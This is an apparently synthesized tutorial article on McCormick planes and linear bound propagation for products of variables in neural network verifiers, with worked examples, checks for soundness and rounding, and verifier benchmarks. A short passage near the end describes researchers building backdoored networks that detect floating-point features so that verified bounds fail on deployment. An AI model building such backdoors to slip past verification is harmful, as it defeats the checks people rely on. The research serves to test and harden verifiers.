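# McCormick envelopes and linear bounds for products of two variables in neural network verification

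## Why a verifier needs linear bounds for products

A McCormick envelope is the region that four planes enclose around the surface z = xy when x and y each lie in a known interval. Specialists in global optimization have used it since the 1970s to replace a product, which is hard to optimize over, with linear inequalities, which are easy. Developers of neural network verifiers adopted it much later. A verifier is a program that proves a statement about a network's output for every input in a region, and most verifiers do this by bounding each nonlinear operation above and below with linear functions. When the operation multiplies two quantities that both change with the input, the standard bounds are McCormick's planes.

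### The verification problem

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so the prediction is right exactly when the margin is positive. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe the usual task as proving that the margin stays positive for every input within ε of a given data point in each coordinate, where ε is the input radius.

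A toy classifier shows what that involves. It reads two numbers, s and t, and computes

x = s + t
y = s − t + 2
v = s − t
r = max(0, v)

The last function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common nonlinearity in neural networks. The first class gets the score xy and the second gets r + 1. At s = t = 1 the scores are 4 and 1, so the classifier picks the first class with a margin of 3. Let ε = 0.5, so that s and t each range over [0.5, 1.5]. A verifier must check whether the margin m = xy − r − 1 stays above zero on that whole square.

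Testing many inputs cannot prove that the prediction is safe on the whole square, because any grid of test points leaves gaps. This function is small enough to check with calculus instead. The margin m rises with s everywhere on the square, so its minimum lies on the edge s = 0.5. On that edge, r is zero and m = (0.5 + t)(2.5 − t) − 1, which is smallest at the two ends. The margin equals 1 there, so it is positive on the whole square and the prediction is safe.

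Finding the exact minimum margin of a real network is NP-complete in general. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work by Katz and colleagues for this result. Verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on the smallest margin. The bound has to be sound, meaning that no allowed input may have a margin below it. If a sound lower bound is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the network may be unsafe, or the bound may just be too loose to prove the property.

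### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic gives the cheapest sound bound. It replaces every quantity with interval bounds, two numbers l and u that enclose it, and computes new intervals from old ones. Adding two quantities adds their lower ends and adds their upper ends. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the ends. For a product of two factors, x in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y], the rule is to multiply each end of x's interval by each end of y's interval, which gives four corner products, and to keep the smallest and the largest. The corners suffice because xy is linear in x when y stands still, so it reaches its extremes at the ends of x's interval, and the same holds with the roles reversed. All four are necessary because signs matter. If x lies in [−1, 2] and y in [−3, 4], the corners are 3, −4, −6 and 8, and the product lies in [−6, 8]; the two lower ends multiplied together give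 3, which bounds nothing.

In the toy classifier, x and y both lie in [1, 3], so xy lies in [1, 9]. The other two terms, v and r, lie in [−1, 1] and [0, 1]. These intervals give a lower bound of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 on the margin, so the proof fails even though the true minimum is 1. The bound is loose because it combines worst cases that cannot occur together. x equals 1 only when s and t are both 0.5, y equals 1 only when t = 1.5, and r equals 1 only when s = 1.5 and t = 0.5. Interval arithmetic cannot rule out this combination because an interval does not include which values of s and t produced its endpoints.

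The same weakness appears in real models. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* that their linear bounds are significantly tighter than those of plain interval propagation.

### Carrying linear bounds backward

Linear bounds keep track of the input. Bound propagation, in the backward form that most of these verifiers use, starts from the margin and works toward the input. At every stage it holds an inequality of the form

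m ≥ A·h + c

where h is the vector of values at some layer, A a row of coefficients and c a constant. Each step rewrites h in terms of the layer before.

Substituting an affine layer h = Wg + b into the bound m ≥ A·h + c gives m ≥ (AW)·g + (A·b + c), with no loss of precision. A nonlinear operation cannot be substituted this way, so the verifier needs two linear functions for it, one that never exceeds the operation and one that never falls below it, both valid on the interval bounds of the operation's inputs. The verifier uses the lower function when the operation's coefficient is positive and the upper function when it is negative, so the substitution never raises the right-hand side. Using the wrong function can make the bound invalid. For example, if x = y = 2, then 3 is a lower bound for xy = 4, but −3 is not a lower bound for −xy = −4.

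The toy margin, m = xy − r − 1, needs one function of each kind. The product has coefficient +1 and so needs a lower bound. Since x and y are both at least 1, (x − 1)(y − 1) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

xy ≥ x + y − 1.

This is one of the four McCormick planes. The ReLU has coefficient −1 and needs an upper bound. The usual choice is the straight line that joins the ends of its graph, from (−1, 0) to (1, 1):

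r ≤ 0.5v + 0.5.

Putting both into the margin gives

m ≥ (x + y − 1) − (0.5v + 0.5) − 1 = x + y − 0.5v − 2.5.

The remaining layer is affine, so exact substitution finishes the pass:

m ≥ (s + t) + (s − t + 2) − 0.5(s − t) − 2.5 = 1.5s + 0.5t − 0.5.

The last step is to concretize this linear function, that is, to turn it into a number by taking its worst value over the input region. Both coefficients are positive, so the worst input is s = t = 0.5, which proves that the margin is at least 0.5. In general, when each coordinate may move by up to ε, the worst value is the value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, here 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. If the region is measured in another norm, the dual norm of the coefficients replaces the sum. For example, if the Euclidean length of the change is at most 0.5, the same linear function gives a lower bound of about 0.71.

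The bound of 0.5 still sits below the true minimum of 1, and in this case the whole gap comes from the ReLU. At s = t = 0.5 the plane x + y − 1 equals xy exactly, while the line lies 0.5 above r. Repeating the calculation with other radii, with fresh interval bounds and planes each time, shows how much the choice of method matters:

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at ε = 0.5 | Proof succeeds for every ε below |
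|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1 | about 0.35 |
| Backward linear bounds | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Exact minimum | 1 | 0.75 |

Between 0.6 and 0.75 the classifier is safe and the linear method cannot show it.

In this example x and y are affine in the input, so their intervals are exact. Deeper in a network x and y are not affine, and the verifier has to compute their intervals first. It does this by treating each intermediate quantity as if it were the output and running a separate backward pass for it, as Shi and colleagues describe. The intervals used in a McCormick plane therefore come from earlier relaxations.

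A verifier could also keep every available inequality and use a linear programming solver, which requires three constraints for each ReLU whose input can take either sign. Bound propagation keeps only one lower and one upper linear function per unit, so it needs only matrix operations much like those used to run the network, which suit graphics processors well. Xu and colleagues call methods of this type, including CROWN and DeepPoly, linear relaxation based perturbation analysis. When they used such a method in a search that splits the problem into cases, it ran about 30 times faster than a basic version that used linear programming. They also point out that linear programming usually gives much tighter bounds unless the linear functions are tuned. α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on bound propagation, won the international verification competition in 2023 and 2024.

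### When both factors vary

Affine layers multiply their inputs by trained weights, which is easy for a verifier because each weight is the same number for every allowed input. If the weight is 3, the product 3x is a straight line in x, and the backward pass multiplies its coefficient by 3.

When the other factor varies too, the slope of the line varies with it. In the toy classifier, substituting the formulas for x and y gives

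xy = (s + t)(s − t + 2) = s² − t² + 2s + 2t,

and the inequality m ≥ A·h + c has no place for s² or t². Extending it to hold quadratic terms would help only briefly, since another product further on would turn quadratics into fourth-degree polynomials, and minimizing those over a region is a hard problem again. So the verifier has to replace the product with something linear.

If a curve bends only one way, a tangent bounds it on one side and a chord bounds it on the other. This approach does not work well for the surface z = xy, which bends both ways. It curves up along the line x = y, where z = x², and down along x = −y, where z = −x². The tangent plane at x = y = 2 is 2x + 2y − 4, and xy minus this plane is (x − 2)(y − 2). That difference is +1 at (3, 3) and −1 at (1, 3), so the tangent plane is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

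Another idea is to fix one factor at an end of its interval. Since y is at least 1 and x is positive, xy ≥ x is a sound linear bound. In the backward pass above, it gives m ≥ 0.5s + 1.5t − 1.5, which concretizes to −0.5, so the proof fails. The bound fails because it doesn't account for the increase in xy when y rises above 1. The plane x + y − 1 has a coefficient for each factor, so it succeeds on the same problem.

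Many neural networks multiply two varying quantities. The gates of a recurrent network such as an LSTM multiply a number between 0 and 1 by a stored value. Attention, the central operation of a Transformer, multiplies queries by keys and then multiplies the resulting weights by values. Gated linear units, including the SwiGLU layers of many language models, multiply two projections of the same input, and polynomial layers consist mostly of such products. Products can also appear outside the network. Shi and colleagues verify networks that read electricity demand and propose an operating plan for power plants, and the physical constraints on that plan contain products.

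### From global optimization to neural networks

The planes predate all of these architectures. McCormick (1976), in *Computability of global solutions to factorable nonconvex programs*, wanted to find the global minimum of functions with many local minima. He gave a computable procedure for building a convex problem that underestimates the original, and used it to rule out regions that cannot contain the global minimum. Slides on the BARON solver, hosted by the optimization software company GAMS, define a factorable function as one built recursively from sums and products of single-variable functions. As an example, they split the square root of exp(xy + z ln w)·z³ into seven intermediate variables, each the result of one simple operation. Three of the seven are products of two varying quantities. A verifier similarly treats a neural network as a graph of simple operations and bounds them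 one at a time.

*Multi-Variate McCormick Relaxations* (2012) credits McCormick's 1976 framework with two rules, one for products of functions and one for putting one function inside another. Al-Khayyal and Falk settled how tight the product rule is in a 1983 paper on minimizing x·y plus convex terms. Al-Khayyal's *Jointly Constrained Bilinear Programming* (1986) recalls their method, which replaces each product with its convex envelope over the current box, solves the easier problem, then cuts the box into four and repeats. The convex envelope is the highest convex function that never exceeds the product on the box, and it equals the larger of McCormick's two lower planes. *Sequential Convexification of a Bilinear Set* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2020) restates the 1983 result in terms of the whole region by saying that McCormick's relaxation is the convex hull of the surface w = xy over the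 box, so no smaller convex region contains the surface.

That guarantee covers one product over a full box, but verification problems often have more structure. Rahimian and Mehrotra note that the convex envelope of a sum of products can be tighter than enclosing each product separately. Over a box, this is possible only if some variable occurs in more than one product. No variable does in a plain dot product, such as an attention score, so adding up the envelopes of its terms gives the envelope of the whole, as Al-Khayyal records. The factors may also depend on the same input, as x and y do in the toy classifier, so that some points in the box cannot occur. For products of functions, *Multi-Variate McCormick Relaxations* derives a relaxation at least as tight as McCormick's and often tighter.

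Global optimization had become a field with its own solvers and surveys; Neumaier's *Complete search in continuous global optimization and constraint satisfaction* (2004) focuses on techniques that provably find every solution. Neural network verifiers began handling products of variables late because they first targeted feed-forward networks, which multiply only by fixed weights. For recurrent networks, Ko and colleagues searched for bounding planes by gradient descent in 2019. Shi and colleagues judged that too slow for Transformers, where products are central to attention, and in their 2020 paper they replaced the search with formulas that take constant time per product. They use two of McCormick's four planes, the lower plane l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y and the upper plane u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y.

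## How to write the four McCormick planes and check them

The two planes that Shi and colleagues used in their 2020 paper, and the two they left out, all follow from one fact: a product of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. Each factor has two gaps, the distance down to the lower end of its interval and the distance up to the upper end:

x − l_x, u_x − x, y − l_y, u_y − y

None of these is negative anywhere on the box. Multiplying a gap of x by a gap of y therefore gives a nonnegative number. With the two lower gaps, the multiplication gives

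(x − l_x)(y − l_y) = xy − l_y x − l_x y + l_x l_y ≥ 0

Moving everything except xy to the other side gives xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y, which is the lower plane L1. The two upper gaps give L2 in the same way. Pairing a lower gap with an upper gap produces −xy, so the inequality turns round and gives an upper plane:

(x − l_x)(u_y − y) = u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y − xy ≥ 0

| Plane | Formula | Distance from xy | Exact on the edges |
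|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y | xy − L1 = (x − l_x)(y − l_y) | x = l_x and y = l_y |
| L2 | u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y | xy − L2 = (u_x − x)(u_y − y) | x = u_x and y = u_y |
| U1 | u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y | U1 − xy = (x − l_x)(u_y − y) | x = l_x and y = u_y |
| U2 | l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y | U2 − xy = (u_x − x)(y − l_y) | x = u_x and y = l_y |

All four formulas have the form px + qy − pq, where p is an endpoint of y's interval and q is an endpoint of x's. One lower plane uses both lower endpoints, and the other uses both upper endpoints. Each upper plane uses one lower and one upper endpoint.

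The last column follows from the third, because a product of gaps is zero wherever either gap is zero. Each plane therefore touches the surface z = xy along two edges of the box, which include three of its four corners. At the remaining corner both gaps have their full width, and the plane differs from xy by w_x w_y. Along each edge, one lower plane and one upper plane touch the surface. On the edge x = l_x, for example, L1 and U1 both equal l_x y, so the envelope has zero thickness there.

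Take x in [1, 3] and y in [−2, 4]. The widths are 2 and 6, and the formulas give

L1 = −2x + y + 2
L2 = 4x + 3y − 12
U1 = 4x + y − 4
U2 = −2x + 3y + 6

| Point (x, y) | xy | L1 | L2 | U1 | U2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | −2 | −2 | −14 | −2 | −2 |
| (1, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| (3, −2) | −6 | −6 | −6 | 6 | −6 |
| (3, 4) | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (2, 1), the centre | 2 | −1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |

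Each plane misses one corner, by 2 × 6 = 12, and all four are off by 3 at the centre.

### Why no convex region is tighter

*Some Results on the Strength of Relaxations of Multilinear Functions*, by Luedtke, Namazifar and Linderoth, describes the convex hull of the surface as the set of all weighted averages of the surface's points at the corners of the box. This description also gives a short proof of Al-Khayyal and Falk's result.

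The diagonal from (l_x, u_y) to (u_x, l_y) splits the box into two triangles. On the triangle that contains (l_x, l_y), L1 is the higher of the two lower planes, and it equals xy at all three corners. Every point of the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and L1 is linear, so its value at that point is the same weighted average of the values of xy at the corners. A convex region that contains the surface must contain all such averages, so it must reach down to L1 there. The same argument applies to L2 on the other triangle, and to the two upper planes when the box is split along the other diagonal.

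The envelope is convex because four linear inequalities define it. It is a tetrahedron whose vertices are the four points of the surface at the corners of the box, so any convex region that contains the surface also contains the whole envelope.

This proof works only if the factors can reach the corners of the box. According to *Convexification of Bilinear Terms over Network Polytopes* (2023), McCormick's planes generally don't give the convex hull when the factors range over polytopes other than a box. *On convex envelopes of bilinear terms over polygonal domains* (2026) replaces the box with a smaller polygon that has sides parallel to the axes and still contains every reachable pair.

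This matters in the toy classifier, where the factors x = s + t and y = s − t + 2 reach only the diamond with corners (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 3), which contains no corner of the box [1, 3] by [1, 3]. At the center of the diamond, the product is 4 and both lower planes give 3, while the highest convex function that never exceeds xy on the diamond gives 3.75.

### How large the errors are

The errors are easier to compare after rescaling the box to a unit square. Let a = (x − l_x)/w_x and b = (y − l_y)/w_y, so that a and b run from 0 to 1. Then

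xy − L1 = w_x w_y · ab
xy − L2 = w_x w_y · (1 − a)(1 − b)

Used alone, L1 has its largest error, w_x w_y, at a = b = 1. Its average error over the box is w_x w_y/4, since a and b each average one half.

If a method can use both lower planes, its error at each point is the smaller of the two planes' errors. L1 is the better plane where a + b ≤ 1. Its error there, ab, is at most ((a + b)/2)² ≤ 1/4, and it reaches 1/4 only at the centre. Integrating ab over that triangle gives 1/24, and the other triangle contributes the same amount, so the average error is 1/12. The upper planes have the same errors by symmetry.

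| | Largest error | Average error | On [1, 3] by [−2, 4] |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plane | w_x w_y | w_x w_y/4 | 12 and 3 |
| Better of two planes | w_x w_y/4 | w_x w_y/12 | 3 and 1 |

*Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling* (2019) finds the largest error with calculus instead. The derivatives of one plane's error are zero only where the error itself is zero, so the envelope's largest error must lie where two planes meet, and it turns out to be at the centre. *Error bounds for monomial convexification in polynomial optimization* (2017) also places the largest error at the centre.

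Bound propagation keeps one lower and one upper plane per product, so the first row of the table applies, and the result depends on which planes it keeps. The averages weight all points of the box equally. Real activations tend to cluster, so the average error on real inputs can be higher or lower.

### Constant factors, squares and quotients

If y is a constant c, then w_y = 0 and every error in the table is zero. Setting l_y = u_y = c in L1 gives cx + l_x c − l_x c = cx, and the other three planes reduce to the same line. *Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit* (2026) notes more generally that the relaxation becomes exact when either interval shrinks to a single point. A routine for products therefore also handles multiplication by a fixed weight correctly, though direct substitution takes less computation.

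A square is a product whose factors are always equal, so only the diagonal of the box matters. With y = x and x in [l, u], the planes become

L1 = 2lx − l²
L2 = 2ux − u²
U1 = U2 = (l + u)x − lu

For x² on [l, u], both upper planes reduce to the chord joining the ends of the parabola, and no linear upper bound is tighter. The lower planes are the tangents at the two ends. The tangent at any point t, 2tx − t², is also a sound lower bound, and the midpoint is a better choice than either end. The maximum error is w²/4 for the midpoint tangent and w² for an end tangent, where w = u − l.

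For x in [−1, 3], the tangents to x² at the endpoints are −2x − 1 and 6x − 9, and their lowest values on the interval are −7 and −15. The tangent at the midpoint is 2x − 1, and its lowest value is −3. The tangent at zero is the constant 0, which is the true minimum of x². A verifier that applies its general product rule to x² loses precision unnecessarily, so it is better to detect squares and treat them as functions of one variable.

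Shi and colleagues describe bounding a quotient x/y directly as tricky, even with y positive, so they first bound the reciprocal r = 1/y and then the product xr. Since 1/y is convex for positive y, a tangent bounds it from below and a chord bounds it from above.

Suppose x lies in [1, 3] and y in [1, 2], so that r lies in [0.5, 1]. The plane L1 gives xr ≥ 0.5x + r − 0.5. The coefficient of r is positive, so r needs a lower bound, and the tangent at y = 1.5 gives r ≥ 4/3 − 4y/9. Together they give

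x/y ≥ 0.5x − 0.444y + 0.833

with coefficients rounded to three decimals. At (2, 1.5) the quotient is 1.33 and the bound is 1.17. If x could be negative, the coefficient of r in L1 would be negative, and the chord would have to take the tangent's place. The method also needs the lower end of y's interval to be above zero, since otherwise r has no upper bound.

### Four evaluations prove a plane

Plane formulas are easy to mistype, but you can test them at the four corners of the box. The difference between a plane and xy reaches its extremes at corners, for the same reason that xy does. A plane is therefore a sound lower bound on the whole box exactly when it is at or below xy at all four corners, and a sound upper bound exactly when it is at or above xy there. This test works for any plane, including one that an optimizer produced. A correct McCormick plane should also equal xy at three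 corners, and checking this catches mistakes that leave a plane sound but loose.

A good test box has different intervals for the two factors and at least one negative endpoint. Suppose a programmer swaps the two coefficients of L1 and writes l_x x + l_y y − l_x l_y. On the toy classifier's box, both factors lie in [1, 3], so l_x = l_y and the mistake changes nothing. On [1, 3] by [−2, 4], the faulty plane is x − 2y + 2, which equals 7 at (1, −2), where the product is −2.

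Checking corners can also reveal mistakes in published inequalities. *Efficient Algorithm for QCQP problem with Multiple Quadratic Constraints* (2023) extends the chord to quadratic forms. For a positive semidefinite matrix A and a vector x between l and u, it uses the same argument from gaps to claim that xᵀAx ≤ (l + u)ᵀAx − uᵀAl. Over a box, this holds when no entry of A is negative, but it can fail otherwise. For example, the form (x₁ − x₂)² with both variables in [0, 1] equals 1 at the corner (0, 1), where the claimed upper bound is 0. The argument fails here because A has negative entries, which can make a weighted sum of nonnegative gap products negative.

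### Rounding and stale intervals

The algebra above assumes exact arithmetic, but verifiers compute with floating-point numbers. McCormick planes touch the surface along whole edges, so even a small rounding error can make them unsound. For example, if a computer keeps two significant digits and l_x = 1.1 and l_y = 1.3, the constant l_x l_y = 1.43 rounds to 1.4. At the corner (1.1, 1.3), the lower plane then gives 1.43 + 1.43 − 1.4 = 1.46, which is above the true product of 1.43.

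Outward rounding fixes this by always rounding in the safe direction. L1 subtracts l_x l_y, so the verifier rounds that product up, to 1.5, and the plane gives 1.36 at the same corner. For U1, it rounds l_x u_y down. The coefficients of the four planes are copied from the interval ends, so they need no rounding. Blending two planes does require outward rounding, as do the additions and multiplications later in the backward pass.

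Even with perfect rounding, bounds on a network's output in exact arithmetic may not hold for the output a computer produces. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish the two in *No Soundness in the Real World*. The computed output depends on the number format and the order of operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Reordering a sum can also change its result.

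They built networks with backdoors that detect such features of the computer and change the network's behaviour, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed versions correctly. They designed these networks as attacks, so the experiments don't measure how often an ordinary network would cross a verified bound. A margin of 0.5, as in the toy example, leaves far more room for rounding error than one of 0.00001.

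If the verifier tightens an interval after building the planes, the old planes stay sound but can be looser than new ones. For L1, this follows because px + qy − pq equals xy − (x − q)(y − p), so a lower plane of this form is sound whenever p ≤ l_y and q ≤ l_x. Tightening never lowers l_x or l_y, so the old L1 still meets these conditions. For example, if y's interval in the worked box shrinks from [−2, 4] to [0, 4], the old L1 gives 0 at (2, 2) and a new one gives 2, while the product is 4.

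If the interval grows, the old plane may no longer be a valid bound. This can happen when a user raises the input radius but reuses stored bounds. With y in [−3, 4], the old L1 equals −7 at (3, −3), which is above the product, −9.

A partial update is harder to spot because every number was valid at some point. Suppose the code updates the coefficient l_y from −2 to 0 but keeps the old constant, +2. The plane becomes y + 2, which equals 2 at (1, 0), where the product is 0. The simplest safeguard is to compute both coefficients and the constant from the same copy of the intervals, and to run the corner test on that copy.

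### Checking the whole verifier

A verifier with sound planes can still be unsound if its code picks the wrong plane for a negative coefficient or mishandles another layer. In *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) automate the proof that a verifier's mathematical rules are correct. A developer writes the rules in a small language called ConstraintFlow, and a tool called ProveSound checks them for arbitrary network architectures. ProveSound uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic conditions can hold together. The paper's definition of a network includes multiplication of two neurons as a basic operation, so McCormick rules are within ProveSound's scope.

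ProveSound checks the rules as the developer wrote them in ConstraintFlow, but not the large libraries that implement them, which Singh and colleagues consider unsuitable for existing program verifiers. *TorchLean* (2026) reduces the gap between the checked rules and the code that runs by defining the network in Lean, a proof assistant, and using the same definition to run the network and to bound it. A checker in Lean replays each step and accepts the result only if the bounds match.

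Another approach is to check each answer instead of the program that produces it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that anyone can confirm a counterexample by running it through the network, but a claim that none exists needs a certificate and a separate proof checker. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses certificates written in fractions, which exact arithmetic can confirm. McCormick planes would fit this format well. Floating-point numbers are fractions, so checking a plane exactly at the four corners would certify it, provided the certificate also justifies the intervals.

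Most verifiers don't produce certificates, so researchers also test them on networks known to be unsafe. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting the attacks that verifiers run before attempting a proof. They kept a planted counterexample only if strong attacks failed to find it, which left 206. They also mixed in ordinary problems so that developers could not assume every instance was unsafe. A verifier that reports any of the 206 as verified has a bug.

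They found bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The bugs in the first two came from auto_LiRPA, the library that computes their bounds. Its rule for average pooling assumed that pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps, and it gave unsound results without warning when they did. The library's developers have since fixed the rule. Marabou reported 90% of the planted cases as verified on one vision Transformer and all of them on another, and its developers could only guess why.

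Those two Transformers account for 20 of the 206 counterexamples. They are the only models in the set with attention, and so the only ones that multiply two varying quantities. α,β-CROWN made no false claim on them, but this is weak evidence that its product bounds are sound, because a verifier that runs out of time also makes no false claim.

The annual verification competition has adopted a version of the benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples on it and received one penalty, while NeuralSAT found 13 and received eight. The penalties also cover missing counterexamples, so not all of them are for false proofs.

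In 2026 the organizers also began to require that a counterexample meet the specification exactly before it could overturn another tool's proof. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a tolerance, so the same property could have both a correct proof and an accepted counterexample.

The competition's version contains only fully connected, convolutional and ReLU layers. A second benchmark with known answers, which encodes logic puzzles as networks, uses a single hidden ReLU layer. Neither benchmark multiplies two variables, so neither would reveal a faulty McCormick plane.

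The competition includes a vision Transformer benchmark, but nobody knows the right answers to it. In 2023 Marabou reported verifying all of it, and that result was later found to be unsound. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so the results don't show whether ACT's other 77 proofs are correct. Testing them would take Transformers with planted counterexamples, and Zhou and colleagues offer developers their training method for building such models.

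## How to choose one lower and one upper plane by a fixed rule

The backward pass carries one linear function from the margin to the input, so it has no room for two lower planes. Suppose the margin contains k products, each with a positive coefficient A_i. With both lower planes for every product, the bound becomes

m ≥ A₁ max(L1₁, L2₁) + … + A_k max(L1_k, L2_k) + linear terms

where L1_i and L2_i are the lower planes of the i-th product. The right-hand side is no longer linear. It is the largest of 2^k linear functions, one for every way of picking L1 or L2 for each product. An attention score that adds up 64 products has 2⁶⁴ of them, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and each one meets more products further back in the network. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, give this exponential growth as the reason for not carrying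 both planes through a Transformer.

A linear programming solver can handle the maximum without listing all the functions, because it needs only two constraints per product. Bound propagation avoids these solvers because they take a lot of compute, so it usually has to use one plane per side. The choice of plane affects only how tight the final bound is.

### The least-volume criterion

Shi and colleagues (2020) always keep L1 and U1, because no other pair leaves less volume between the bounds. *3DVerifier* (2022), a verifier for 3D point cloud models, follows their derivation and uses the same lower plane.

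Shi and colleagues look for the plane that never exceeds xy on the box and leaves the least volume between itself and the surface. The volume under the surface is fixed, so this is the same as maximizing the integral of the plane over the box.

The best plane must touch the surface somewhere, since otherwise a larger constant would improve it. Suppose it touches on the edge x = l_x. Along that edge, the surface l_x y and the plane are both straight lines. If one line stays below another and meets it between the ends, the two lines coincide, so the plane's coefficient for y must be l_x. Its coefficient for x can then rise to l_y before the plane crosses the surface at the corner (u_x, l_y). This gives L1. Starting from the edge x = u_x gives L2 in the same way.

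Both planes have the same integral:

w_x w_y (l_x u_y + u_x l_y)/2

On the box [1, 3] by [−2, 4], both lower planes have an integral of 12 × (4 − 6)/2 = −12. Both upper planes have an integral of 60, so the volume between a lower and an upper plane is 72 for any pair. Shi and colleagues noticed that the planes tied in both cases and took the first solution each time.

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that the average gap is a linear function of the bound, so every mixture αL1 + (1 − α)L2 has the same average gap as L1 and L2. The derivation above does not find these mixtures because the step that fixes the coefficient of y requires a touching point between corners, and the mixtures touch the surface only at two corners.

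A shorter argument gives every solution. The average of a linear function over a rectangle equals its value at the centre, which is also the average of its values at two opposite corners. A sound lower plane is at most l_x u_y at (l_x, u_y) and at most u_x l_y at (u_x, l_y). Its average is therefore at most (l_x u_y + u_x l_y)/2, with equality only if it is exact at both corners. L1, L2 and every mixture of them are exact there. Any other plane through the same two points rises above the surface at one of the other corners, so no other sound plane reaches the limit.

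Comparing the planes at the centre of the box cannot break the tie, even though the original input often puts the factors near the middle of their intervals. A plane's value at the centre is its average over the box, so planes with equal averages also have equal values there.

What the choice of a pair does change is where the volume lies:

| Pair kept | Gap between the two planes | Edge with zero gap |
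|---|---|---|
| L1 and U1 | w_y (x − l_x) | x = l_x |
| L1 and U2 | w_x (y − l_y) | y = l_y |
| L2 and U1 | w_x (u_y − y) | y = u_y |
| L2 and U2 | w_y (u_x − x) | x = u_x |

On the worked box, the gap between L1 and U1 is 6(x − 1). It is 0 at x = 1, so the planes give the product exactly there, and it grows to 12 at x = 3.

For a ReLU, the same kind of criterion usually does determine which lower line to use. When the input v ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the lower line passes through the origin, usually with slope 0 or 1. The area between this line and the chord above it is u(u − l)/2 for slope 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for slope 1. For v in [−1, 3], the areas are 6 and 2, so slope 1 is better by this criterion.

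auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* lists an adaptive rule of this type as the default for ReLUs, next to rules that always use 0, always use 1, or copy the slope of the chord. The page puts the switch at a chord slope above one, which is a mistake, since the chord of such a ReLU has slope u/(u − l), always below one. The two areas are equal at a slope of one half.

### Same volume, different bounds

Suppose both factors in the worked example depend on a single input t in [−1, 1]:

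x = 2 + t
y = 1 + 3t

They fill the intervals [1, 3] and [−2, 4], but the only reachable pairs lie on the diagonal from (1, −2) to (3, 4). The product is 2 + 7t + 3t², which rises from −2 at t = −1 to 12 at t = 1. Substituting x and y into the planes gives

L1 = −1 + t
L2 = −1 + 13t
U1 = 5 + 7t
U2 = 5 + 7t

| Method | Lower bound on xy | Upper bound on xy |
|---|---|---|
| L1 with U1 | −2 | 12 |
| L2 with U2 | −14 | 12 |
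| Interval arithmetic | −6 | 12 |
| Exact range | −2 | 12 |

L1 is exact and L2 is off by 12, although both planes leave the same volume under the surface. L2 also gives a looser bound than interval arithmetic, which uses no plane.

The lower planes differ because the product is smallest at the corner (1, −2). L1 is exact on both edges that meet there, while L2 is exact only on the other two edges and is 12 too low at that corner. The maximum is at (3, 4), where both upper planes touch the surface, so both give the true maximum.

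If y falls as x rises, only the upper planes differ. With y = 1 − 3t, the reachable pairs run along the other diagonal, from (1, 4) to (3, −2). Both lower planes become −1 − 5t and give −6, the true minimum. The true maximum is about 4.08, while U1 gives 6, U2 gives 16 and interval arithmetic gives 12. A verifier that measures tightness only by volume ignores how the factors move together, which on a diagonal can determine whether the linear bound is tighter or looser than interval arithmetic.

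Huang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for whole networks. They argue that whether a proof succeeds depends on the gap at the input with the smallest true margin, and that the average gap can be a poor guide to it. A small gap at that input is necessary but not sufficient, because the bound may be lower somewhere else. For example, if x and y vary independently over the worked box, the true minimum is −6 at (3, −2), where L2 is exact. But L2 gives a lower bound of −14, its value at (1, −2).

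The best plane also depends on the rest of the margin. If x = 2 + t and y = 1 + 3t as before, but the margin is xy − 10x + 20, the extra terms equal −10t, so L1 gives −1 − 9t and L2 gives −1 + 3t. The lower bounds are −10 for L1 and −4 for L2, so L2 is now the better choice for the same product on the same box. The true minimum is 1.25, at t = 0.5. Shi and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper that the least-volume parameters are optimal for the single operation but not guaranteed to be optimal for the bound on the whole network.

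### Rules a verifier can afford

Always keeping L1 and U1 takes the least computation, because it needs one backward pass and no comparison. But the resulting bounds depend on details that don't affect what the network computes. Flipping the signs of the weights that produce x and of those that produce y leaves the product unchanged, but the L1 of the new factors, −x and −y, is the L2 of the old ones. In the diagonal example, this changes the lower bound from −2 to −14. Similarly, writing yx instead of xy swaps U1 and U2, which raises the upper bound from 6 to 16 when y falls as x rises.

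A verifier can avoid much of this by trying both candidates. It runs the backward pass once with L1 and U1 for every product and once with L2 and U2, concretizes both results, and keeps the larger lower bound on the margin. This is sound because both bounds hold for every input. This roughly doubles the work, but with the same interval bounds the result is never worse than that of the fixed pair.

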